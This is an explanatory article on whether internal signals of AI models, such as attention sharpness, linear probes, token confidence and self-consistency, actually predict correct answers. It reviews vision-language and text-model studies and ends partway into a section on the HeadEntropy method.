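# When intuitive signals inside AI models fail to show whether an answer is correct

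## What it takes for a signal to predict a correct answer

People who use or oversee AI models often judge whether to trust an answer by something other than the answer itself, such as the model's stated confidence or the part of the input it focused on. A signal is any quantity that someone reads from a model or its output and takes to show how far to trust the answer. Signals can mislead. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, had to tell whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was tightly focused on the dog, but it wrongly answered no.

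To test whether a signal predicts correct answers, researchers need questions with known answers. They mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and the signal has to predict this mark, called the correctness label.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models are transformers, and so are the vision-language models that also accept images. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work to people without a technical background. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The list for one token after one layer is a hidden state, and each number in it is an activation. Vision-language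 models process images in much the same way, but they cut each image into patches and treat each patch as a token.

Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) illustrate this with the word "bank" in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The model starts from a general-purpose list of numbers for the word, and attention heads then bring in information from neighbours such as "water", "mud" and "fish", which point to a riverbank. Each head gives every available token a weight $a_i$ that sets how much the token contributes, and the weights add up to one. Attention entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, measures how widely a head spreads these weights. It is zero when one token gets all the weight and highest when every token gets the same. A second component, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms each token's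 numbers separately, so attention is only part of the computation, and information can change substantially after a head has brought it in.

The model converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The probabilities of the tokens in the answer give one obvious signal, token-probability confidence.

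Other signals don't require access to the model's internal workings. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, stated confidence and self-consistency. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. To measure self-consistency, researchers run the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculate the share of runs that give the most common answer. If that answer appears in seven runs out of ten, self-consistency is 0.7.

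A saliency map is a heatmap of the input regions to which some method attributes the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) introduced the original version, which calculates how much the score for a given class would change if each pixel changed slightly. The pixels with the largest effect appear brightest. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also covers Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works on a late layer of the network and keeps only the regions that raise the class score. Neither calculation uses the correct answer. The steps are the same for a wrong class as for a right one, so a wrong class can get an equally tidy map.

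A linear probe, by contrast, learns from correctness labels. This simple classifier multiplies each activation in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. A researcher fits the weights on questions with known answers, then tests the probe on different questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares a probe to a stethoscope because it works from outside the model, and the model may not use what the probe detects.

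### Causing an answer, explaining it, and predicting whether it is right

For a signal to help us decide whether to trust an answer, it must differ between right answers and wrong ones. A signal can be part of the computation that produced an answer, or explain why the model gave that answer, without differing in this way, though these three properties are easy to confuse.

Researchers establish a hidden state's causal role by intervening on it. In activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues built into their tool, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores a hidden state, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored state replacing the original. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the state carried the information that decided the answer. If the model had wrongly learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, the same swap would change the output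 from "Rome" to "Lyon", and the experiment would count as equally successful. Wrong outputs depend on hidden states as much as right ones do, so showing that a state affects the answer doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

Attention to the right evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because later layers can mishandle what an attention head retrieves from an image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deep layers often attend to the correct evidence even when the final answer is wrong.

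How well a probe can read information from a model's hidden states does not reliably show whether the model uses that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. They then compared linear probes, which tried to recover the count from hidden states, with patching, which moves a hidden state from one image into another. In the middle layers, moving the hidden state of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such states poorly. In the last layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but moving the same states had no effect, so the model was no longer using the information there. These probes predicted the count, not whether the model's answer was correct. *Decodability is Not Causality*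 (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that classifies statements as true or false. Switching off the internal features most closely aligned with that probe changed the model's behaviour less than switching off other features did.

A probe can still help someone decide which answers to check, even if the signal it reads has no causal role, as long as that signal keeps tracking errors. But the probe's success is not proof of how the model works.

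A model's explanation can help an observer predict its answers without showing whether they are correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the paper's test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then guesses what the first will say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Across 18 models and 7,000 such pairs, the explanations removed a net 11% to 37% of the wrong guesses, so they did provide information about the models. But the score compares each guess with the first model's answer, not with the patient's true diagnosis. If a model diagnosed heart disease from age alone and said so, its explanation would be perfectly faithful,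 and an observer could use it to predict every answer, including the mistakes.

A signal can also predict whether an answer is correct while revealing little about whether an explanation of that answer is faithful. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) examined models that receive a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, but it was at best weakly related to how faithful a word-by-word explanation of the same decision was. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.38 in either direction.

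### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure of how well a signal separates right from wrong is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counted as half:

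$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-),$$

where $C^+$ is the score of the right answer and $C^-$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.5. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The 0.9 and 0.8 are both higher than either wrong answer's score, so four pairs are ranked correctly. The 0.6 is higher than the 0.5 but lower than the 0.7, which adds one more correct pair. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

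AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Del and colleagues chose it for this reason to compare stated confidence with self-consistency, two signals with different scales. AUROC also does not depend on how common wrong answers are, so a signal with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when errors are rare.

Some studies instead report the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the signal and correctness, with right answers coded as 1 and wrong answers as 0. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the signal has the same average for right and wrong answers. For the five answers above, it is 0.58. Unlike the AUROC, it changes with the spacing of the scores and the share of wrong answers, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

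Five answers would be far too few to conclude anything. A 95% confidence interval, which is unrelated to the model's confidence, gives the range of values compatible with the data by the conventional standard. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new test sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, recomputes the measure on each, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. When a test set holds several answers to each question, Kirin redraws whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

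The number of wrong answers often limits the precision of an AUROC estimate more than the size of the test does. Brom measured an AUROC of 0.905 (interval 0.862 to 0.943) for Jev, a commercial model, on 1,000 Portuguese requests. Jev was right on 94.7% of them, so all the evidence about errors came from 53 answers. A confidence score that ranks answers well can still be high for wrong ones. Jev gave a confidence of 0.97 or more to 819 answers, and six of those were wrong.

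### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration describes groups of answers and doesn't show which answers in a group are wrong. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one and each tie counts as half.

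A model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model whose scores are just above one half for one class and just below it for the other. Applied to correctness, this would be a model that reports 51% whenever it is right and 49% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC would be 1, but the two numbers would each be 49 points away from the actual success rates of 100% and 0%.

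Bad calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. If answers given with 99% confidence are right 70% of the time, one can relabel 99% as 70%. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that rescaling scores without changing their order cannot improve discrimination. This follows from the definition of AUROC, which depends only on the order. A method needs new information to better separate right answers from wrong ones.

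Good average calibration can also hide bad calibration in part of the data. Brom sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. One version of Laya, an open model, had a gap of 4.5 percentage points across all Portuguese requests after a correction for overconfidence, but the gap was 31 points on requests about dates and times.

### What the signal buys, and what a cheaper one would

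In practice, a signal is used to decide which answers to accept and which to withhold or pass to a person. A risk-coverage curve shows how well this works. It plots the error rate among the accepted answers (risk) against the share of answers accepted (coverage) as the least trusted answers are dropped step by step. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea of a classifier that can abstain to work by Chow in 1970. The idea is now used in medicine, for example in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), where the program keeps its most confident classifications and defers the rest.

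At full coverage, the five answers from before have an error rate of 40%. Dropping the answer with a score of 0.5, which was wrong, lowers the rate to 25%. Dropping the 0.6 then removes a correct answer and raises the rate to 33%, and dropping the 0.7 leaves no errors. An uninformative signal gives a flat curve on average, because the answers it removes are wrong as often as the ones it keeps. The curve also shows how many errors there were to begin with, which the AUROC does not, so two models whose signals have the same AUROC can have very different error rates at 70% coverage.

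A new signal should be judged by how much it adds to simple baseline predictors, because beating chance is easy. Long solutions and solutions made up of improbable tokens are wrong more often, and both properties are easy to measure. Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT, a small reasoning model, to predict whether the model's solutions to school mathematics problems were right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.745, where chance is 0.5, but length and token probability together reached 0.731. Combining all three gave 0.797, so the hidden states added 0.066 to the baseline, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.112. On a set of logic puzzles, the first estimate of the gain was larger, at 0.141, but the test contained only about 19 wrong answers. The interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290, so the gain could be trivial or very large.

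A baseline also helps expose confounds, which are outside factors that make a signal look related to correctness. The most obvious is question difficulty. A teacher who predicts failure on every hard problem will often be right without looking at the student's work, and a probe can succeed in the same way. Kirin controlled for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

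The correctness labels need checking too. When Kirin reran the mathematics test on 600 other problems with the original limit on solution length, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. When the limit was doubled, 94.2% of the answers from which a final number could be extracted were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong came from solutions that had hit the limit, so a signal tested against these labels is scored partly on how well it predicts which solutions will be too long.

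## Sharp visual attention in vision-language models

The wrong answer about the dog's collar comes from a study of the common belief that a vision-language model's answer deserves more trust when the model concentrates its attention on the relevant part of an image than when its attention is scattered. Mann and colleagues call this the Attention-Confidence Assumption. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains what text models do. Testing this assumption is easier than settling that debate because it requires only attention maps and correctness labels.

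### From an attention map to two numbers

The study covers three open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters each, and PaliGemma, with 3 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) The attention analysis used 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 came from the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions designed to lead models to report objects that aren't in the image. Another 2,000 asked the models to count objects or describe their arrangement, and 90 were open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench.

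A model produces a separate attention map for every head, layer and answer token. For each layer, the researchers averaged the maps over heads and answer tokens, then rescaled the weights on the image patches to add up to one. The spatial entropy, $H_s$, is the attention entropy of these weights. LLaVA cuts an image into 576 patches, so its spatial entropy lies between 0 and log 576, or about 6.4. The quantity $e^{H_s}$ is the number of equally weighted patches that would have the same entropy, so an entropy of 4.5 corresponds to about 90 patches.

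Entropy ignores position. Attention split between opposite corners of an image can have the same entropy as attention on one compact object, so the second measure counts separate areas of focus. The researchers kept only the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, joined those that share an edge, and counted the resulting clusters, $K_{\text{tot}}$. The score is

$$C_k = K_{\text{tot}} - 1,$$

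so zero means a single focus. Sharp attention has low values on both measures. If the assumption were true, both would correlate negatively with correctness.

### Almost no relation to correctness

The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even with a correlation of −0.047, entropy would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness. On POPE alone, the attention measures had an AUROC of 0.503 for LLaVA, 0.505 for PaliGemma and 0.501 for Qwen2-VL. A different method of finding clusters changed the correlations by about 0.01.

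A trained classifier might find a pattern that two simple summaries miss, so Mann and colleagues trained one to predict whether an answer was correct from 11 features of the attention maps, including the entropy and fragmentation of each layer. Its accuracy was 52% to 55%, which is close to chance if right and wrong answers are equally common in the test. If the test instead reflects how often the models were right, always guessing "right" would beat the classifier, since LLaVA answered 67.6% of its questions correctly and PaliGemma 78.6%.

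A larger classifier, a neural network given LLaVA's averaged attention maps from all 32 layers (18,432 numbers per question), predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. Attention maps therefore contain information about correctness, but not in a form that someone could see by checking whether a heatmap looks sharp.

### How attention can matter without predicting errors

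To test whether the models rely on the patches they attend to, the researchers hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These drops are measured against the complete image, not an image with a random 30% of patches hidden, so they may partly reflect how much of the image was hidden.

The test also concerns the content of the patches more than the attention weights. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, replaced learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, and found equal or better performance on most datasets. According to their lay summary, they did this in selected layers. The two results are compatible because hiding the chair removes the evidence, while replacing the weights in some layers still lets the model receive information from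 every patch. Together, the results suggest that the models need the image but often don't need the exact pattern of attention.

Even when attention is focused on the right evidence, later layers can misinterpret it. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined by hand, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one, the model attended only to a chair but answered no when asked whether there was a chair. Conversely, attention was scattered, with an entropy above 4.5, in about 22% of correct answers. Most of these were answers to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, for which broad attention is appropriate.

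Sharp attention could therefore predict correct answers on one type of question and wrong answers on another, and the two effects could cancel when the types are pooled. But POPE contains only questions about whether an object is present, and the AUROC there was also close to 0.50, so mixing question types can't be the whole explanation.

Mann and colleagues' explanation is that attention locks early. At layer 2, LLaVA's spatial entropy drops by about 2.5, a twelvefold reduction in the effective number of patches. The entropy then hardly changes for about 28 layers and rises again at the last layer. The hidden states of the image patches also change little between layers 5 and 28. On this account, the attention map still reflects a choice made many layers earlier when the model settles on a word. They call this symbolic detachment.

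Of the three models, this explanation fits only LLaVA. PaliGemma does not lock early, and Qwen2-VL's attention sharpens again at layers 17 and 25, yet attention predicted correctness no better in those two models than in LLaVA.

Raw entropy may fail for a simpler reason. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives high attention to certain image patches unrelated to the word it is processing. These patches stay in the same places from word to word. Their hidden states have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the marker that opens a text, which attracts heavy attention in language models although it carries little meaning. Removing the patches did not hurt the model's performance. The entropy formula treats them like any others, so a very low entropy can mean that an irrelevant patch received most of the attention. This may have happened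 in the collar example, since its entropy of 0.321 corresponds to about 1.4 patches, which is very few for a whole dog.

### Signals that did better

Mann and colleagues compared attention with several other signals on the same POPE questions. The simplest was self-consistency over ten sampled answers, which had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness and takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time (interval 88.4% to 92.8%), only slightly above Qwen2-VL's overall accuracy of 87.4% on these questions.

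Another signal uses the logit lens, a technique from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. It converts the hidden states of earlier layers into token scores, as the model itself does only with the last one, and so shows which token would be ahead if the computation stopped there. From these scores the study calculates a truth margin at each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta M_\ell = z_\ell(y^\star) - \max_{y \neq y^\star} z_\ell(y),$$

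where $z_\ell(y)$ is the score of token $y$ and $y^\star$ is the token for the correct answer. A positive margin means that the correct token leads all others.

The margin shows roughly when a model settles on an answer. In LLaVA it stays flat until about layer 16, and right and wrong answers are furthest apart at layer 24. PaliGemma's margin peaks at layer 14 of 18. In the collar example, "yes" gained through layer 10, but "no" was ahead by layer 14. The study also measured how much attention and the multilayer perceptrons each contributed to the margin's growth at its peak. The perceptrons contributed 82.1% in LLaVA and 68.2% in Qwen2-VL, which fits the view that errors arise mainly after attention has retrieved the evidence. But they contributed only 47.6% in PaliGemma.

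The best results came from probes trained on hidden states, with the layer chosen separately for each model. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on POPE.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Truth margin | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Trained probe on attention maps | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
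| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Trained probe on hidden states, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probes did not lead on every benchmark. In the companion paper *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) also report results for the same models on VQAv2, which has general questions about images, and TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the image. Token-probability confidence beat the hidden-state probe in three of the six comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the AUROC was 0.892 for confidence and 0.795 for the probe.

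The researchers also tested whether LLaVA uses the information that the probe detects in its hidden states. When they switched off the five hidden-state units that mattered most to the probe, accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Switching off five random units had no effect. On questions about identifying an object, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%. The researchers concluded that LLaVA depends on a fragile bottleneck in its late layers, but the overall drop is only four answers, and the drop on object questions probably also comes from only a few. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, switching off about half the units in one layer changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

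### Weak points in the comparison

The pooled correlations are close to zero, but pooling can hide a relation that exists in one model. Mann and colleagues analyzed each model separately, using the attention heads with the most influence on the output. For PaliGemma, attention features explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness. An $R^2$ of 0.08 corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.28, or to an AUROC of about 0.69 if the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions. The 8% figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of several results. For the other two models, the same analysis gave correlations below 0.1.

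Comparing attention's 0.503 with the hidden-state probe's 0.956 is also unfair, because only the probe learned from correctness labels. The hidden-state probe should instead be compared with the trained attention probe, which scored 0.725. That still leaves a gap of 0.23, but the attention probe's first layer alone has almost 19 million weights, and POPE supplied fewer than 1,000 questions to train them on. A better-designed probe might extract more from attention.

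It is also unclear which layer gave the 0.956. The appendix reports an AUROC of only 0.620 for a linear probe on LLaVA's final hidden state, which is worse than the attention probe. Yet the study recommends starting with layer 31, the last of LLaVA's 32 layers (numbered from 0), when building such a monitor. Either the last layer is a poor choice or the two probes differ in some other way. The companion paper by Mann and colleagues describes one version of the probe as a small neural network, while the main paper calls it a linear classifier, which might explain some of the gap between the two scores.

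A probe on a yes/no benchmark can also score well by detecting which answer the model gave. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present. It gets 850 right, and in all 150 mistakes it says yes when the object is absent. Every "no" is then correct, and a probe that uses only the model's answer has an AUROC of 0.71. This is too low to explain 0.956, but it is almost halfway from chance to that score and close to PaliGemma's 0.738. Calculating the AUROC separately for "yes" and "no" answers would remove the problem.

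A more basic limitation is that calculating the truth margin requires the correct answer. At the last layer, the margin is positive exactly when the correct token has the highest score, so its sign gives the same information as the correctness label. Researchers can use the margin to study where errors arise, but not to check an answer when they don't already know the correct one.

The results for self-consistency and token-probability confidence are hard to reconcile. When the answer is a single word, sampling it ten times roughly measures the probability that the model assigns to that word, so the two signals should perform about equally well. On POPE, however, self-consistency had an AUROC of about 0.79 and token-probability confidence about 0.54. Asked to count three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92%, yet according to the study, repeated samples on such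 questions often vary between "Three" and "Four". The study sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so "Four" would have been the only candidate and all ten samples should have agreed. Perhaps the confidence was read from a different token than the one that decided the answer. If so, the confidence baseline was too weak, and the other signals' advantage over it is smaller than it appears in the table. In the collar example, the model gave its "no" a probability of just 54.6%, so token probability, the signal that takes the least computation, would already have marked the answer as doubtful.

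Several of the reported numbers don't match. The list of benchmarks gives 1,000 POPE questions, but two figures based on POPE give 2,500 per model. Three models answering 3,090 questions would produce 9,270 answers, yet the intervals around the correlations are about as wide as 3,090 answers would give. A conference abstract of the companion paper by Mann and colleagues mentions more than 50,000 samples. The companion paper also reports probe results for POPE that are identical, to three decimals, to those for the 90 open-ended questions of LLaVA-Bench. If the test set was a fifth of POPE, as the main paper describes, Qwen2-VL's AUROC of 0.971 was calculated on a set with only about 25 wrong answers.

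These discrepancies weaken the exact probe results more than the finding about attention, which is a simple correlation that others can recompute with the released code. That finding may not hold for the strongest current systems, since LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and all three models are far smaller.

### Attention on the right evidence, with the wrong answer

Spatial entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but not whether it falls in the right place. To check whether it does, Liu and colleagues used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each image that contains the evidence. Most of the questions required reading something in the image, such as a number on a receipt or a word on a sign. For six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, the researchers compared attention on patches inside and outside the boxes, separately for right and wrong answers.

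Early layers attended mainly to the text of the question. Deeper layers shifted towards the image and gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly. The researchers call this "seeing but not believing". In one failure, the model attended to the right area but connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the words often appear together in its training data.

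Liu and colleagues also use AUROC to measure how well each layer locates the evidence. Here it is the chance that a random patch inside the box gets more attention than a random patch outside it, and it does not measure whether the answer is right. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over all layers was 0.84, and the four best layers averaged 0.92. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the figures were 0.65 and 0.80.

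LLaVA's attention found the evidence most accurately at layers 14, 15, 17 and 19, in the middle of the range where it should be stale according to the early-locking account. The two studies used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the accuracy at layer 19 makes it hard to describe the attention there as left over from layer 2.

Liu and colleagues don't calculate how well attention to the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their result doesn't rule out a weak relation between that attention and correctness.

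They still used attention to improve answers. Their method averages and smooths the attention maps from the layers that locate evidence best, then darkens the parts of the image that received little attention. The model then answers the question again from the altered image. Across eight models and four benchmarks, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. One step replaces any patch whose attention weight is more than ten times that of all its neighbours, and leaving it out lowered the score by about 2.5 points. This fits the finding that isolated patches can receive high attention without being relevant.

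The average gain isn't all due to a model's own attention. Extracting the maps from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for those models. The largest improvement, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, which received highlights from a model that scored 73.4% on the same benchmarks. The four models that used their own maps gained about 5.5 points on average. The new prompt also included an instruction to answer only with words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches on questions about text. In a separate test, a prompt to focus on the relevant evidence had almost no effect, but it did not include that instruction.

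### Other ways to measure attention

Some studies do find more errors when attention is scattered. In *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped questions by attention entropy and found that accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8, which they describe as a strong negative correlation. But grouping makes the correlation look stronger than it is, because averaging within each group hides the variation between individual answers. If the questions were spread evenly over that range of entropy, an 11-point decline would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.54 and a correlation of about −0.07. That is slightly outside the interval in Mann and colleagues, but too weak to help much in deciding which answers to check.

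Image complexity is also a likely confound. Ge and colleagues found that images with more texture and more varied colours produce more scattered attention. Such images may also be harder, in which case entropy would partly measure visual clutter.

A more refined measure gave better results on a narrower task. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, had models describe 1,000 photographs and tried to identify the objects in each description that weren't in the photograph. They first used a separate model to divide each image into categories such as sofa, dog and floor. They then added up the attention within each category and calculated the entropy over categories instead of patches. This corrects a flaw in raw entropy, which counts attention spread evenly over a large sofa as scattered. The final score is

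$$R = M\,(1 - E),$$

where $M$ is the total attention that the object's word gives to the image and $E$ is the entropy over categories, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over the middle layers, the score separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best existing method in the comparison reached 0.749.

The score multiplies the focus of attention by its total amount, so this result doesn't show how much each contributes. An object's position in the text could also matter. When Song and colleagues raised the limit on the description's length from 64 to 128 tokens, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph rose from 6.6% to 13.3% with ordinary decoding, which suggests that invented objects tend to appear late. If attention to the image also falls as the text grows, a detector could do fairly well using an object's position alone.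 Song and colleagues did not include that baseline.

Attention to the image does fall in this way in newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested GLM-4.6V-Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 900 questions from three benchmarks. Between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer, attention to the relevant part of the image fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. At the end of the answer, attention to the whole image was lower for wrong answers than for right ones in all nine, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

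This relation with correctness was hard to exploit. The model's average uncertainty about its token choices over the whole response already predicted errors well. When Raghu and Pandev added attention features and tested the combined predictor on a benchmark it had not been trained on, it often performed worse, because the link between low attention to the image and errors varied by task. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level science questions, confident answers with little attention to the image were more likely to be wrong for two of the three models. This was not the case on MathVista, a set of math problems with diagrams, probably because a model that has read the numbers off a diagram can finish the calculation without attending to it again.

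The researchers then tried withholding the 5% of accepted answers with the least attention to the image and accepting others in their place to keep coverage at 90%. This lowered the error rate by up to 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro and raised it by 1.2 to 1.9 points on MathVista. Across the 18 tests on an unfamiliar benchmark, it helped in six and hurt in twelve. To benefit from this rule, a monitor would first have to recognise whether a question requires the model to keep attending to the image, which the researchers treated as known.

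## Attention spread in text models, where the signal partly works

In some text models, a simple average of how widely the attention heads spread their weights separates right answers from wrong ones, even without training on correctness labels. This result dates from 2026. The best-known experiments on attention in text models are older and instead tested whether attention explains a model's output.

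### The 2019 debate about explanation

Researchers often highlighted the words that a text model attended to most and presented them as the reason for its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, with a layer of attention on top. If attention explains an output, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and this measure averaged only 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. In a recurrent network, the hidden state for one word already contains information from the others, so a high weight on that state isn't a weight on that word alone.

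Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network's score for the review being positive stayed at 0.01. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few informative words determined the decision and moving attention away from them changed it.

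Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the item with the highest attention weight, rescaled the other weights and checked whether the network still put the document in the same category. The category stayed the same for at least 84% of the documents in each of four datasets, although attention in these networks was typically spread over ten or fewer sentences. Removing items from highest to lowest attention changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them at random, but ranking them by how strongly the decision responds to each weight often required even fewer.

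In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that a network learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights that someone inserts by hand show little about what the network could have learned. They ran four tests:

- They trained networks with equal attention weights. On two news datasets, these did almost as well as networks with learned attention, which makes such data useless for the debate.
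- They retrained networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes, it varied a lot.
- They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 0.75. With equal weights it had 0.40.
- They trained whole networks to copy the original outputs while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On the diabetes task, the weights from such a network gave the simpler model an F1 score of only 0.50.

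Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to the computation or only plausible to a reader.

None of these tests compared attention between right and wrong answers. Serrano and Smith state that their analysis doesn't use the true labels. Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test comes closest to addressing correctness. On film reviews, a network with very different attention had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, so good performance doesn't require one particular attention pattern. Within a single network, attention could still look different when the network makes a mistake.

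### How HeadEntropy measures spread

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested for such a difference in language models. Their method, HeadEntropy, starts from the way a head computes its weights. The head gives each available token a raw score $x_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

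If the score of token $i$ rises slightly, its weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = p_i(1-p_i).$$

This rate is highest for a weight of 0.5 and close to zero for weights near 0 or 1. The Jacobian, $J$, is the table of all such rates, with one entry for each pair of a weight and a score. Its trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, which pair each weight with its own score. Because the weights add up to one,

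$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Suppose a head gives four tokens the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares add up to 0.52, so the trace is 0.48. Four equal weights have a trace of 0.75, and a head that puts all its weight on one token has a trace of zero. The trace measures spread because it is the chance that two tokens drawn at random according to the weights are different. It rises and falls with the 2-Rényi entropy, $H_2 = -\log \sum_i p_i^2$, which is closely related to the attention entropy used for images.

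HeadEntropy averages the trace over the tokens in a stretch of text and then over all heads in the model. A high average counts as a sign of a wrong answer. The method uses attention weights the model has already computed and adds less than 1% to the compute needed to produce the answer.

### The idea that training settles attention

Ostmeier and colleagues decided in advance, on theoretical grounds, that a low trace should indicate a correct answer. They hypothesized that correct answers rely on associations that training has reinforced, and that the attention patterns behind those associations have stopped changing. A high trace means that a small change in the attention scores would change the attention weights a lot, so it would mark a pattern that further training could still change.

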